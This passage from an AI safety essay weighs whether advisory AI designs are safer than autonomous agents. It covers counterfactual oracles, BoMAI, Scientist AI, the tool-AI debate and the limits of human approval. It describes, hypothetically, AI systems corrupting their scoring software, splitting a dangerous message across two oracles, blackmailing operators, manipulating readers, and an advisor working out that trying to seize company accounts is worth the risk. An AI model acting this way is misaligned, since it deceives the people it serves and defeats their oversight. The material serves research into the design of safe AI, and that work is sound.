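The design limits both how much feedback the oracle gets and which questions the director can ask. The oracle gets feedback only on answers that the director never sees, so if erasures happen once in 50 questions, it gets one scored answer per 50 questions on average. An automated system also has to be able to check the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure occurs. The director could ask about bankruptcies, which appear in public records. Asking which supplier to choose is harder, because people usually check a recommendation by following it, and when an erasure occurs nobody knows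 what the recommendation was.

But the answers can be as long as the director likes, and several questions can share one erasure event, with their scores added together.

The argument fails if the oracle can manipulate the automated system that scores it. An output that corrupted the scoring software could earn a high reward without any human reading it. The argument can also fail if the director loses one answer to an erasure and asks a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's hidden forecast would then be scored after the director had acted on the second oracle's forecast. Both oracles could end up predicting the effects of a published forecast, which the design was supposed to prevent.

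The company could also bring back selection for influence by running several counterfactual oracles and keeping the one whose published answers had worked out best.

### Limiting what the advisor can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, works for questions that need a human judge. People always read its answer, but the oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that they have checked in advance, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that.

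The oracle's reward depends on a single question. Suppose the list names five companies, and the question is which one's stock will do best next week. In one scheme that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, the oracle gets 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second, and so on down to 0 for last place. The reward can also depend on opinion. To find out which of many research projects is most promising, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seemed to turn out.

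The oracle must choose its answer from a list that contains no message that would free it. Its reward covers only one question, so it gains nothing from being trusted more on the next one. But it can still gain by giving an answer that people make true by acting on it, for instance if investors buy whichever stock it names.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. They consider questions worst when naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. For example, the director would have to avoid asking which of five small suppliers will grow fastest, if the company's own order would determine the answer.

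Answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe. That allows 32 different answers, but the director's question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. The designers might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can judge the first half without the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The director would read the whole message and release both oracles, and both would collect the higher reward.

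The same could happen with one oracle whose reward added up over many questions. The solution is to break the question into parts that people can check separately, then give the oracle its full reward for each part before moving on to the next.

A drawback of a short list is that it leaves no room for explanations. From an oracle limited to 5 bits, the director can learn which supplier to choose but not why, since even a one-page memo contains thousands of bits.

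The design also depends on somebody knowing which answers are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke are mainly concerned with the oracle's release, which a "yes" is very unlikely to cause. But an answer can also do more ordinary harm to the director's company. In the supplier example, a single bit was enough to steer the company into a permanent contract.

### Settling the reward before anyone can act

An advisor could safely give longer answers to questions that need human judgment if its reward were final before anyone could act on the answers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops this idea into a design called boxed myopic artificial intelligence, or BoMAI. It is "myopic" because it tries to maximize its reward only for the current episode, one session with a human operator.

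The operator sits with the computer running BoMAI in a sealed room that no information can leave. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

Suppose the director is the operator and asks for a plan for the coming year. BoMAI could write a plan that would lead the company to buy it a lot of computing power. But the director has to leave the room to carry out any of it, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Influence over the outside world comes too late to increase BoMAI's rewards, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it "unambitious" and present it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

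They also found a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn how its actions lead to rewards, and it could conclude that its reward is either the number the operator types or the number the computer's memory ends up holding. Both explanations fit its experience equally well, because these numbers are the same as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But a system that planned using the second explanation might try to trick the director into having someone change the stored number after the session.

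Cohen and colleagues favor the harmless explanation by giving BoMAI an initial bias against models of the world that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more units starts out about a thousand times less probable, other things being equal. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory, because it only has to track the room.

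*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) tightens this penalty by also counting the internal states of the program that runs the model, since doubling the number of states provides as much storage as another unit of memory.

BoMAI plans each episode using the model it considers most probable at the start of that episode. A model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode can affect. According to the safety theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1.

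The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from a public leaderboard of simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. For each task, they found the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Tasks described by two or three numbers needed networks 8 to 20 units wide, while those described by 24 numbers needed 400 or 1,600 units.

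This fits the general idea that larger environments take more memory to model. But the assumption compares one room with and without the world around it, and the researchers hadn't found data on that kind of comparison. They don't claim to have settled the question.

The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes it will take before BoMAI uses only benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue that the early period should be safe too, because BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, probably well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an intuition.

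Nobody could run BoMAI as described. The proofs require it to consider a set of models that includes the true one, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and hope that its design can be adapted for practical systems. They compare it to minimax, a theoretical method for choosing moves in games, which came long before the game-playing program AlphaZero.

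Even in a practical version, the director would have to reward the advice before anyone had tried it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference, so the design does not reduce the reward for influencing the operator inside the room.

They consider this a manageable failure, because people can find mistakes later and improve the procedure. For example, if one plan turned out to be faulty, the director could ask in a later session for the best argument that the next plan would fail. This reply works well for mistakes that people can notice and repair, but less well for a permanent contract with the wrong supplier.

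BoMAI's designers take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat, since outside events don't affect its reward. But it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defense works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, or can safely do nothing.

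The 2021 paper suggests two variants that might produce better answers. In one, two AI systems in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. In the other, the operator writes down the probability of a future event after hearing from BoMAI, and BoMAI scores higher when the operator's forecast is more accurate. BoMAI predicts outcomes as if its actions had no effect on them, so it has no reason to rig them.

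### Training that ignores consequences

The oracles and BoMAI are safe only if the advisor pursues the reward its designers chose. BoMAI does so by definition, but Turner's objection to the power-seeking theorems applies to a neural network trained to approximate it. If the network learned some other goal, perhaps from human writing, it could still try to influence people even though doing so earned it no reward.

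The Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to prevent such goals from forming. They hoped it would help scientists do research, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and help people build more capable AI safely. They suggested that it could avoid self-fulfilling predictions by making forecasts for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, much as the counterfactual oracle does.

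*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal argument for the central component, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training pushes its estimates toward those that Bayes' rule would give from broad initial assumptions and a fixed set of data. The paper calls the predictor "disinterested" because it should have no stake in what its predictions bring about.

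The key requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of the system's released outputs never influence which version is selected. This rules out training on users' ratings, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the one whose published forecasts came true most often. Developers may include later events in the data for a future version, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

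The paper illustrates the formal requirement with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The published forecast affects the odds of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 using only accurate forecasts, by announcing a 75 percent chance of a step to the right whenever the marker is below 5 and a 25 percent chance whenever it is above.

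In this example, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so its forecast of a step right from +3 must equal its forecast of a step left from −3. The plan for reaching +5 breaks this rule because it gives 75 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second. But a plan to keep the marker near 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit.

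They also require only that the training process be even-handed, not that every predictor pass this test, since a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway. The process must not favor a predictor that steers toward +5 over one that steers toward −5, but it could still produce either by accident.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

Scientist AI also differs from today's language models in its predictor's data, which would label each record as either an observed fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a claim that somebody made. For example, "L's sales manager wrote in March that L is financially sound" would be labeled a claim.

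To explain why the manager wrote this, the predictor would have to consider whether it is true and whether the manager had other reasons to write it, such as wanting a sale. The director could then ask whether L is financially sound and get an estimate instead of an imitation of what a sales manager would say.

Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain many claims. If L is sound, for example, that would help explain what its auditors, customers and rivals all say about it. The researchers treat this as an assumption to test by experiment. They set out requirements for the labeling but don't provide a finished algorithm, and the full design calls for training the predictor without starting from an existing language model.

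### Deciding which predictions to release

A separate program, called the scaffold, selects what to publish from the predictor's output, following written rules. For the bank whose customers react to forecasts, the scaffold could query the predictor for what would happen after a forecast of 10 percent and after one of 99 percent. Both would come true, so a rule could have the scaffold publish the less harmful one. The forecast would still be just as influential, but people could read and change the rule that selects it.

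The scaffold also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It compares the two probabilities using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the probability is 1 percent without the answer and 2 percent with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. If the threshold for an increase is 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

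A guardrail that checks one answer at a time can miss harm that builds up slowly. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass, but if their effects added up, they would raise the probability from 1 percent to about 36 percent. An advisor's influence over the director could grow through a series of recommendations that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues recognize this and say that developers must separately check, or assume, that the whole series of releases stays within an acceptable limit.

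### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm in the right places could get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and prove that

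chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

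The proof takes only a few lines if one accepts that C_bad has a limit. Showing that the two numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

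That number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. In practice, they could easily have a common cause. A predictor that failed to recognize the early signs of emotional dependence, for instance, might misjudge thousands of replies. Whether dangerous predictors are rare therefore depends on how many separate mistakes they need to make, which may be far fewer than the number of bad answers.

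The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors. It could still favor them by accident if whatever made them dangerous also made them easier to learn. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

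They also give a simpler result that doesn't involve C_bad. If training brings the predictor close enough to the ideal probabilities, and a system using those probabilities behind the guardrail would be safe, the trained system will be safe too. This result covers only the end of training, whereas the theorem is supposed to cover every step.

The safety argument applies only to harm from goals hidden in the predictor itself. It leaves out:

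- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and dangers that the data don't reveal
- data or initial assumptions that someone has manipulated to produce harmful predictions
- misuse and hostile questions
- several predictors interacting with one another
- AI agents that use the predictor to choose their actions

The last exclusion matters a lot for advice. The company's IT department could write 100 versions of a request for more computing power, ask the predictor how likely the director is to approve each, and send the one with the best chance. Even if the predictor answered every question honestly and had no stake in the result, the system as a whole would still be choosing the request most likely to persuade the director.

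### The influence that remains

All four designs remove the reward for at least some kinds of influence, but people still act on the answers:

| Design | What earns the reward | How the advisor can still affect events |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Accurate answers that nobody reads | People act on the answers they do read |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | The result of one question | Its answer can make itself come true |
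| BoMAI | The operator's approval during one session | The operator acts on its advice afterward |
| Scientist AI | Matching the probabilities that the data support | People or AI agents act on its predictions |

The counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI go furthest in removing the incentive, since neither gains anything from a reader's reaction. The low-bandwidth oracle can still gain from making its answer come true, and BoMAI can still gain from persuading the operator. But the latter two can handle questions that only a person can judge, which the counterfactual oracle can't. Scientist AI would be the most widely useful of the four if it worked, but it depends on the most untested assumptions.

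Removing the incentive to influence readers helps a lot even if the influence remains. A counterfactual oracle may cause a supplier to fail by predicting its failure, but it has no incentive to choose forecasts that do this, so its effects on the company shouldn't accumulate in one direction. BoMAI might talk the director into a bad plan to get a good rating, but it would gain nothing from making the director easier to persuade next year.

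None of the designs would stop the director from coming to rely on the advisor, or from losing skills as people do in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The company would then be less able to notice if a later version of the advisor, perhaps trained in the ordinary way on customer ratings, gave worse advice.

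## Whether a goal-directed advisor is any safer than an autonomous agent

Few companies would put up with an oracle that sometimes erases its answers, or would seal an executive in a room with BoMAI. The director's company probably has an ordinary advisor, which answers at length and whose developers trained it partly on people's reactions. The argument that such an advisor is no safer than an autonomous agent with the same goal has five premises:

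1. The advisor has an outcome-directed goal.
2. Influence over people would help it achieve that goal.
3. It can predict how its readers will respond to what it writes.
4. Readers act on its advice.
5. Readers can't tell harmful advice from good advice.

If all five are true, the advisor can get people to do what an agent would have done directly. But the argument depends on all five, and if each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33 percent.

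Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses this method on the broader argument that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities to the premises and estimated the overall risk at about 5 percent by 2070, then raised the estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

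### Testing the premises

An advisor may have no goal about outcomes. Williams and colleagues studied a model that learned to steer its users through training on ratings, but this may have been only a habit. Developers have more control over whether an advisor has such a goal than over the argument's other premises, because they choose what to reward.

If the advisor has such a goal, influence will usually help the advisor achieve it. The benefit may be too small to justify any risk, especially if people seldom follow the advice. But an autonomous agent with the same goal would have the same reason to seek influence, so this premise doesn't show that either is safer than the other.

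An advisor needs to know how people will react to its advice, and that knowledge would also help it mislead them. An agent that runs a factory could schedule machines well without understanding people, but an advisor to the factory's director has to know which explanations the director will understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues that a system can't give people useful instructions without considering how different statements will affect them.

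Predicting how the director will react to one memo is much easier than predicting how the director, the board and three suppliers will react to one another over a year. An agent that acts directly depends on fewer of these uncertain reactions.

People act on AI advice, at least in the small matters researchers have tested. Compliance rates like those in the book and petition experiments are high enough to make a misaligned advisor dangerous, though not as dangerous as an agent that can act without asking anyone.

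Whether people can recognize harmful advice depends mostly on its subject. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a driver soon notices bad directions. The director has no such test for a three-year supply chain plan, and may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Advice can also be harmful without containing a false statement. The prosecutor in the persuasion model reported every test result honestly and still got 30 innocent people convicted.

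Even if all the premises are true, they mainly support the conclusion that a goal-directed advisor can be dangerous too, which is weaker than the claim that it is no safer than an autonomous agent. An autonomous agent can usually send messages as well as act, so it has all of the advisor's options and more. The advisor could match it only if people promptly did everything the agent would have done itself. However, people may watch an agent more closely than an advisor, so the same message might work better coming from the advisor.

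They also cover only an advisor that slants its advice to serve its own goals. An advisor with no goals of its own could still search for the plan that best achieves the director's aim. If that plan gathers power and people carry it out, the result could be just as harmful.

### The 2012 debate about tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that researchers worried about AI had neglected a safer design. Google Maps compares many routes, scores them and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver, who can ignore the route or ask for another. Karnofsky suggested that a far more capable AI could work the same way. Such a "tool" would calculate which action best achieves an aim, then show people that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation but carry out the action itself.

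Yudkowsky replied that the comparison with maps leaves out most of the difficulty. A driver's aim is simple, and a route consists of roads, which the driver already understands. A plan to cure a disease could affect the world in more ways than anyone could read about, so the software would have to select which effects to show. It would need an accurate model of what people care about to select well, and would have to predict their reactions to explain the plan well. Making a tool safe would therefore involve many of the same problems as making an agent safe.

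Karnofsky's distinction helps with slanted advice, since a navigation program with no stake in which route a driver takes has no reason to mislead the driver. It helps less when the program's search leaves out a relevant consideration. A program that scores routes only by travel time may send thousands of cars down a quiet street past a school, even though it has no goal concerning the school or the drivers.

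A similar dispute concerns Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that Bengio and colleagues proposed. Critics object that it would become an agent if people asked it which action works best and then took that action. Defenders reply that acting on a predictor's answers doesn't make the predictor an agent. When the company's IT department uses the predictor to pick the most persuasive budget request, the goal belongs to the department, and the director could get equally accurate answers about how to resist.

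This reply seems right about the predictor, which gains nothing by favoring either side, but it doesn't protect the director from the department.

### Searching for a plan that works

Yudkowsky developed the worry about plans in a 2021 online conversation with Richard Ngo, who worked on OpenAI's Futures team. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, Yudkowsky thinks much AI safety work is like an inventor responding to criticism of a perpetual motion machine by adding more pulleys. Restricting an AI to advice could similarly leave the underlying problem unsolved.

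Ngo suggested an AI system that would write plans for people to look at but not carry them out. Yudkowsky asked what would make this safer. If a superintelligent system designed microscopic machines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between the system sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person reading them and retyping them into an email. He thought the important question was how the system had chosen the plan.

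The Alignment Newsletter (2022) summarizes the argument that the simplest way to get plans that could change the world is to use a "consequentialist" process, one that chooses actions for their consequences. Such a process forecasts what might go wrong, which could include people standing in the way, and looks for ways around it.

Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, treats this danger as separate from anything the AI wants. The post is a fictionalized version of a conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth. Its example is a list of all the plans that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. In the dialogue, Wentworth argues that most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources, and that most of those acquire them in ways that conflict with human values, because human values are complicated and a plan can violate them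 in many ways. The problem lies in searching the list, so it arises with an oracle that only prints what it finds as well as with an agent.

Suppose the director asks how the company could become the country's largest maker of its product within three years. Improving the product might work, but rivals could improve theirs too. Buying the only source of a key material would leave rivals with fewer ways to respond, so a plan that includes the purchase is more likely to succeed. An advisor that ranks plans only by their chance of success will recommend that plan.

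The power in this example goes to the company, not the advisor. An ambitious human consultant might well suggest the same thing, and competition law exists partly for that reason. But an advisor that could search far more plans than any consultant might find effective ones that the law doesn't cover.

A plan could also hand power to another AI system. In a comment on the post, Nate Soares, who had moderated the conversation between Yudkowsky and Ngo, pointed out that nobody can write a complete plan for a complicated aim in advance, because events could turn out in too many ways. Soares listed what an oracle could do if someone asked for one:

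- report that it has found no plan
- run out of memory or time
- propose a plan that relies on another reasoning system to make decisions as events unfold
- ask for regular updates and recommend one step at a time

The first two are useless. If the plan relies on another reasoning system, that system has to be safe. If the oracle directs every step, its role is much closer to an agent's than the word "oracle" suggests. Soares added that some hard goals, possibly including curing cancer, might not need this much adjustment along the way.

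Other commenters explored the same difficulty by asking whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Martin Randall calculated that if each move in a prepared 40-move sequence were 98 percent forced, the whole sequence would go as planned only about 45 percent of the time. A director with an ambitious aim could not rely on a fixed plan either, and would have to keep coming back for advice. Repeated consultation can increase reliance, so even an advisor with no goal of its own could leave the director unable to manage without it.

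Ngo hoped that training could produce a system that put 99 percent of its effort into solving the problem and 1 percent into manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He granted that a planner built to solve only imaginary problems might be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone gave it a real problem, only "one line of outer shell command" would separate it from a system that acts.

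A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* found it shallow to say that a single command could turn a planner into an agent. The commenter's comparison was a loaded gun, which is one trigger pull away from killing someone, but people who know how guns work can explain which ways of handling one are deadly. The comparison seems fair. That risk is worrying, but it doesn't show how dangerous the planner is while a person still decides what to do with its plans.

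### Where the argument begins to apply

Ngo's main objection was that the argument proves too much. Commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other aims:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
- found a billion-dollar company
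- take over the United States
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure in each case, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs win without seeking power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to suppose that it held for the galaxy. Anyone who thinks it holds for curing cancer therefore has to explain why that case is more like the galaxy than like the other three.

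People need a lot of initiative and long-term planning to cure a disease, but an AI might not. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo notes that AI has solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems much less general than people had expected to need. Human brains are also poorly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, so an AI might outdo people at medical research while being much less inclined to pursue goals in the world.

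The commenter DaemonicSigil proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while starting a billion-dollar company is hard and constantly involves other people. Ngo agreed this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

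Zvi Mowshowitz and Garrett Baker both attributed the safety of chess programs to their narrow world, in which designers can describe every legal move and exactly what counts as winning. Mowshowitz noted that a person who had to win at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rather than study the game. A general AI might similarly find that the surest way to win involved actions outside the game. Ngo accepted this but thought it missed the question, because although a highly capable agent may misbehave on almost any task, the first AI able to do a particular task need not be such an agent.

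In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky had already treated formal proofs as a possible exception, because an AI could produce one without reasoning about the physical world and a computer could check it. Ngo and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about tasks in the middle of the list.

The director's aims fall in that middle range. Many harmless plans would find a cheaper supplier, but fewer would let the director dominate an industry in three years, and rivals that might resist give the advisor a reason to prefer plans that weaken them. The danger probably grows with the ambition of the aim, and there may be no sharp line between safe and dangerous aims. The director can reduce the danger by asking for less or by ruling out more of the ways to achieve the aim.

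### Picking out the acceptable plans

As a precaution, people can read each plan and reject the harmful ones. How well this works depends on the ratio of harmful plans to good ones and on how often readers misjudge a plan.

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, doubted that the rarity of good plans was a serious obstacle. Each yes-or-no distinction can halve the number of candidates, so finding a one-in-100 plan takes about 7 distinctions, and a one-in-10-billion plan about 33. Oliver Habryka objected that each distinction could take a lot of work. If judging a plan takes ten hours and only one in 100 million is good, someone judging plans picked at random would need about 100,000 years to find one.

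Steinhardt answered that people can compare flawed plans without waiting for a perfect one, train a model to imitate their judgments, and use that model to search for better plans. Researchers had used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with people choosing which of two attempts looked more like one. But judging which of two backflips is better is much easier than judging which of two corporate strategies will do less damage.

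A commenter called JBlack considered a judging process that wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, about 10,000 good plans pass for every harmful one. If there are 10^50 harmful plans for each good one, 10^44 harmful plans pass for every good one. Steinhardt replied that people could lower the error rate by checking again and using other sources of information. JBlack pointed out that the checks wouldn't be independent, so a plan that wrongly passed one might well pass the next.

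Nobody knows the real ratio, and it must vary enormously between aims. But the calculation shows why an honest reader who is right 99.9999 percent of the time might be good enough for choosing a supplier and useless for a much more ambitious aim.

Training also poses a dilemma, according to another commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*. If developers reward plans that seem likely to succeed, however unpleasant, the AI will produce effective plans that nobody should use. If they reward only plans that look nice enough to carry out, they give the AI a reason to manipulate whoever reads the plans.

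This commenter was answering someone who had imagined an AI's plan for making paperclips. The plan began with manipulating the operator, so the operator stopped reading and never carried it out. Others in the discussion thought this unrealistic for a competent AI. If people are going to carry out the plan, their reactions affect whether it works, so a planner that understands people would allow for those reactions as it would for the limits of a robot arm.

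That reply depends on whether the system chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A planner that described every plan faithfully, whether or not the director would approve, might well reveal that it was seeking power. But rewarding it for approval would push it to consider the director's reaction, so training meant to make an indifferent planner acceptable could give it a reason to slant its advice.

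One suggestion in the same discussion was to test each plan for manipulation by predicting whether reading it would make the operator look more favorably on later plans. This comes close to measuring η, which is how strongly a message builds reliance in Oberman's model. The test could catch an advisor that was cultivating the director's trust, but it would also flag excellent advice, which earns trust honestly. A flag would therefore be a better reason to examine a plan closely than to reject it.

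### What the person in the middle adds

People who must approve each step protect a company in several ways, though each protection can weaken:

| What people add | How it protects the company | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Someone may notice a mistake before it spreads | Competition from firms whose AI acts at once |
| Refusal | One person can stop a harmful step | Trust built up by a long record of good advice |
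| Second opinions | Another reader may see what the director missed | Advice too complex for either reader to check |
| A written record | Investigators can look for a pattern later | More messages than anyone can read |
| Readers with different interests | A plan that needs several people can fail with any of them | Trust in the same advisor by all of them |
| No direct copying or spending | Each new copy or payment needs approval | Permissions granted in advance to save time |

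Human approval can become a formality when an advisor makes too many recommendations. A director who approves ten a day can think about each. With 500 a day, spending even 30 seconds on each would take more than four hours. Even a careful reader who had a 90 percent chance of catching each harmful recommendation would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of stopping all of 50.

A second opinion helps only if it is independent. If two reviewers each miss one harmful recommendation in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 100 will get past both. If both ask the same AI model to explain the recommendation, they may miss the same one in ten. This is more likely when the analysis is complex, because people who can't follow it themselves have little choice but to ask an AI model.

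People are better protected from an advisor's plan when it needs several of them to agree than when it needs only one of many readers. If a plan, such as a merger, needs five managers to agree and each independently has an even chance of doing so, it succeeds only about 3 percent of the time. But if an advisor needs just one of its 1,000 readers to do something, such as leak a password, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, somebody almost certainly will.

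The clearest difference between an advisor and an agent is that an advisor can't copy itself or spend money without a person's help. An agent with a bank account and server access could pay for computers and run copies of itself overnight, while an advisor would have to talk someone into every payment. But developers already run a popular advisor in many conversations at once, which gives it something like copies. These can't coordinate unless people or software carry messages between them, but they may all steer people toward the same outcomes because they had the same training.

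An advisor can also use the director's legal authority and reputation, which an agent would have to forge or persuade someone to lend. Where these matter more than speed, an advisor with a compliant director could accomplish more than an agent that presented itself to everyone as a machine.

Competition works against all these protections. If a rival's AI buys materials the moment prices fall, the director's company may lose money every time it waits for approval. The company could respond by letting the advisor place small orders itself, then larger ones. This could happen without any push from the advisor, though an advisor with an outcome-directed goal would have a reason to recommend it.

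### When seeking power would be worth the risk

Whether an AI system would use its means to seek power also depends on what else it could do. Under Carlsmith's conditions, seeking power is rational for a system only if it can plan and understand what power would bring, cares about outcomes, and sees trying for power as better than its best alternative.

The comparison of options can be written as a simple inequality. Trying is worthwhile if

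p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the chance of success, S is the value of success to the system, F is the value to it of trying and failing, and B is the value of its best alternative, which might be doing its job honestly.

Take an invented case with S = 100 and B = 60. An autonomous agent tries to seize control of the company's accounts. It has a 50 percent chance of success, and the company will shut it down if it fails, so F = 0. An advisor with the same goal needs the director to agree to three further steps, each with an even chance, which reduces its chance of success to about 6 percent. The value of trying depends heavily on what a refusal costs:

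| System | Chance of success | Value if it fails | Expected value of trying | Value of not trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 50% | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Advisor, if a refusal costs little | 6.25% | 58 | 60.6 | 60 |
| Advisor, if refusals count against it | 6.25% | 50 | 53.1 | 60 |

The autonomous agent does better not to try to gain power, because failure would be obvious and do it serious harm. The advisor does slightly better to try if a refusal does it little harm. A rejected recommendation looks like an ordinary bad idea, and the director may forget it by the next day. Needing approval therefore makes the advisor much less likely to succeed, but it can also make an attempt less risky.

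On these numbers, the advisor succeeds only about one time in sixteen, so the company is safer with it than with an agent that tries to gain power and has an even chance of succeeding. But the advisor might make more attempts, and small ones could be hard to tell from honest advice. The company could discourage them by recording every recommendation that would increase the advisor's budget, access or influence, including those the director turned down, and by replacing an advisor that made too many.

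But if the director came to trust the advisor enough to agree to each of the three steps 90 percent of the time, the advisor's chance of success would rise from about 6 percent to 36 percent. A refusal would also do the advisor less harm, since a director who trusts it is more likely to excuse a strange suggestion. The advisor's position would then be much closer to the agent's, even though it still couldn't make payments itself.
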